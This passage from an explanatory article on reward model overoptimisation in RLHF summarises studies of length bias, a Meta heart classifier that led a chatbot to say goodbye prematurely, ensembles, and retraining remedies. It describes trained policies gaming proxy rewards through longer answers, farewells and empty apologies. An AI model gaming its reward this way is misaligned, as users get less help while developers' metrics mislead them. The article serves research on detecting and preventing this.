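|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
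| Wins against starting model, length as reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer answers. On Stack Exchange, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain that way. The scores from the reward model with 80% accuracy still had a correlation of 0.67 with length, and a developer could not have guessed this from its accuracy.

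The last row comes from policies whose reward depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. They did about as well as policies trained with the learned reward models. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers. But the length reward also changed answers in other ways. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive text.

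### The classifier that learned to say goodbye

Han and colleagues checked their heart classifier, a good/bad classifier fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, in three ways before using it, including a test for length bias. They then measured what happened with real users. The classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations, all more recent than the training data. In the earlier comparison of ten chatbot versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with live changes in hearts. Its correlation with answer length was only 0.10.

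The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on the heart classifier was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted probability of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
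| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts went up, but with a weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The helpfulness score also fell by 0.25. If the score is on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, people would prefer the baseline's answers roughly 56% of the time. The true loss could be larger, because the reward model that produced this score was also used in training and may have overrated some answers.

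A ROC-AUC of 0.85 on later conversations showed that the classifier had learned a lasting pattern in who gives hearts and when, but not what would happen if the chatbot started to say goodbye at other times. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Scoring farewells highly is therefore correct on held-out logs and raises ROC-AUC. Those logs came from a chatbot that presumably said goodbye mostly when the user was leaving, so they contained few premature farewells for the classifier to get wrong.

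The correlation of 0.95 came from a stronger test, which could have exposed a classifier that recognised hearts in old logs but couldn't predict the effect of a new model. But nobody had directly optimised those ten versions for hearts, so the test couldn't show whether the correlation would hold under optimisation.

In this case it mostly did. The average prediction rose by 18% and 33%, compared with 9.7% and 28% for real hearts. Both predictions lie within the 95% intervals of the live results, which run from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. (Only the relative changes are comparable, probably in large part because rebalancing the training data had inflated the predictions.)

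The length check also worked. Average length changed by only 1% with the smaller weight and 2% with the larger one, so the chatbot did not collect hearts by writing more. But a correlation with length can't reveal a problem with farewells. With a similar check for the word "bye", or for whether an answer ends with a question, the researchers could have seen the risk before training.

Farewells explain little of the rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, the increase in their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would add only about 2% to total hearts. Han and colleagues think the main cause was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. They had also found that the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

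### When the labels themselves are the wrong goal

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward model's score kept rising while the quality it was supposed to predict fell. At Meta, by contrast, the classifier predicted hearts and users did give more hearts, but hearts were only a stand-in for usefulness. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments do not capture this gap between the labels and the quality they stand for, because the labels in a simulation are true by definition.

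A developer needs different evidence to detect each problem. If the reward model's scores no longer match the labels, new labels of the same kind will reveal the mismatch. Suppose a reward model learned from annotators' judgments of accuracy, and the language model's answers get higher average scores during training while annotators mark fewer of them as accurate. The developer should then stop training earlier or improve the reward model.

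If the labels don't match the goal, testing on more labels of the same kind will only confirm that the model learned to predict them. Ten million more hearts would have made Meta's classifier better at predicting hearts, but a chatbot trained on it might have become even less helpful. Detecting this requires a separate measure, such as whether an answer is true or solved the user's problem.

### Labelling the trained policy's answers

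The most direct check is to label answers from the policy during and after training. This takes far fewer labels than finding the same mistake before training. In the example with a KL penalty of 0.5, more than half of the trained policy's answers are empty apologies, so a sample of ten would almost certainly include several. At Meta, a sample of 100 answers from the version with the highest weight would have had a 94% chance of including at least one "bye".

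Detecting a general loss of quality takes more labelled answers. With 200 from each of two checkpoints, a fall from 70% to 60% good answers is only about twice the standard error of the difference. Both checkpoints should answer the same prompts, and the annotators should not know which checkpoint wrote each answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that high average accuracy on held-out data can hide a reward model's systematic failures on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. It recommends looking at answers with extreme rewards during training, as well as at calibration and KL divergence. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends looking for answers that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. These are recommendations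 rather than experimental results, but they draw attention to the answers that training will make more common.

### Using several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five and compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose one of the five has learned to overrate a particular bad answer:

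| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated answer | 6, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Sound answer | 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.45 |

The average favours the overrated answer, while the other two methods favour the sound one.

Experiments by Coste and colleagues showed the same difference. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward and, in some runs, made 25% of the training labels wrong. Best-of-N sampling led to no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised variance, but it did when they averaged the scores and the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved final performance by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

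With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also reduced performance considerably. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

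An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Five heart classifiers trained on the same logs would all learn that farewells get hearts, and their lowest score for "Bye! Sending Love!" would still be high. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Testing and removing surface features

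A developer can test a reward model for known shortcuts without training a policy. To check whether the model favors long answers, the developer can measure the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, as Singhal and colleagues did with eight answers per prompt. A correlation across all prompts can be low simply because some questions need longer answers than others. To check whether the model favors farewells, the developer could add "Bye! Take care!" to a few hundred held-out answers and see how much the scores change. These tests need no new labels, but the developer has to think of each feature first.

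Removing a shortcut is harder. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data so that the preference labels no longer favoured longer answers. They also tried adding artificial pairs in which an answer written for the prompt was marked as better than one written for a different prompt. With good/bad labels, a developer could similarly match prompts with answers written for other prompts and label these examples 0.

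| Reward model trained on | WebGPT accuracy, length correlation | Stack Exchange accuracy, length correlation | RLCD accuracy, length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced lengths | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Added mismatched pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On Stack Exchange, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy by eight points, but the judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. The judges favouring longer answers can't explain this, because the resulting policy's answers were much shorter, at 148 tokens compared with 257. A developer who chose by validation accuracy would have rejected the better reward model.

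The same method failed on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed and the policy got worse. Adding mismatched pairs preserved or improved accuracy on all three datasets, but clearly improved the policy only on Stack Exchange. Penalising length during PPO often stopped the reward from rising at all.

### Retraining on what the policy now writes

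Once a developer has found answers that the reward model overrates, the natural remedy is to label them correctly and train it again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of doing this regularly. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each, the final true reward rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one stage to four adds $1.39\,\beta d$, as does going from four to sixteen. These are projections rather than experimental results, and they assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances add up. The pattern can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. The gain comes from correcting errors outside the original data, so fresh labels would not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

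A developer who has no new labels can reuse the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model every few policy updates and gives more weight to old answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. This did significantly better than the baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires the starting policy's probability for every training answer, so it doesn't suit data collected from many unknown models. It also can't supply labels for kinds of answer that the old data don't contain. If the policy changes enough, the weights become as unequal as in the example with the apologies.

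Training the classifier on new reactions to Meta's most heavily optimised chatbot might have lowered its scores for repeated goodbyes, but it would still have predicted hearts rather than helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only while the helpfulness score stays high, instead of adding the two scores, but they left this for future work. In their experiment, they limited the problem by giving hearts a smaller weight. The version with a weight of 0.1 achieved about a third of the most heavily optimised version's gain in hearts, but it lost 0.07 points of helpfulness instead of 0.25 and did not get stuck repeating goodbyes.
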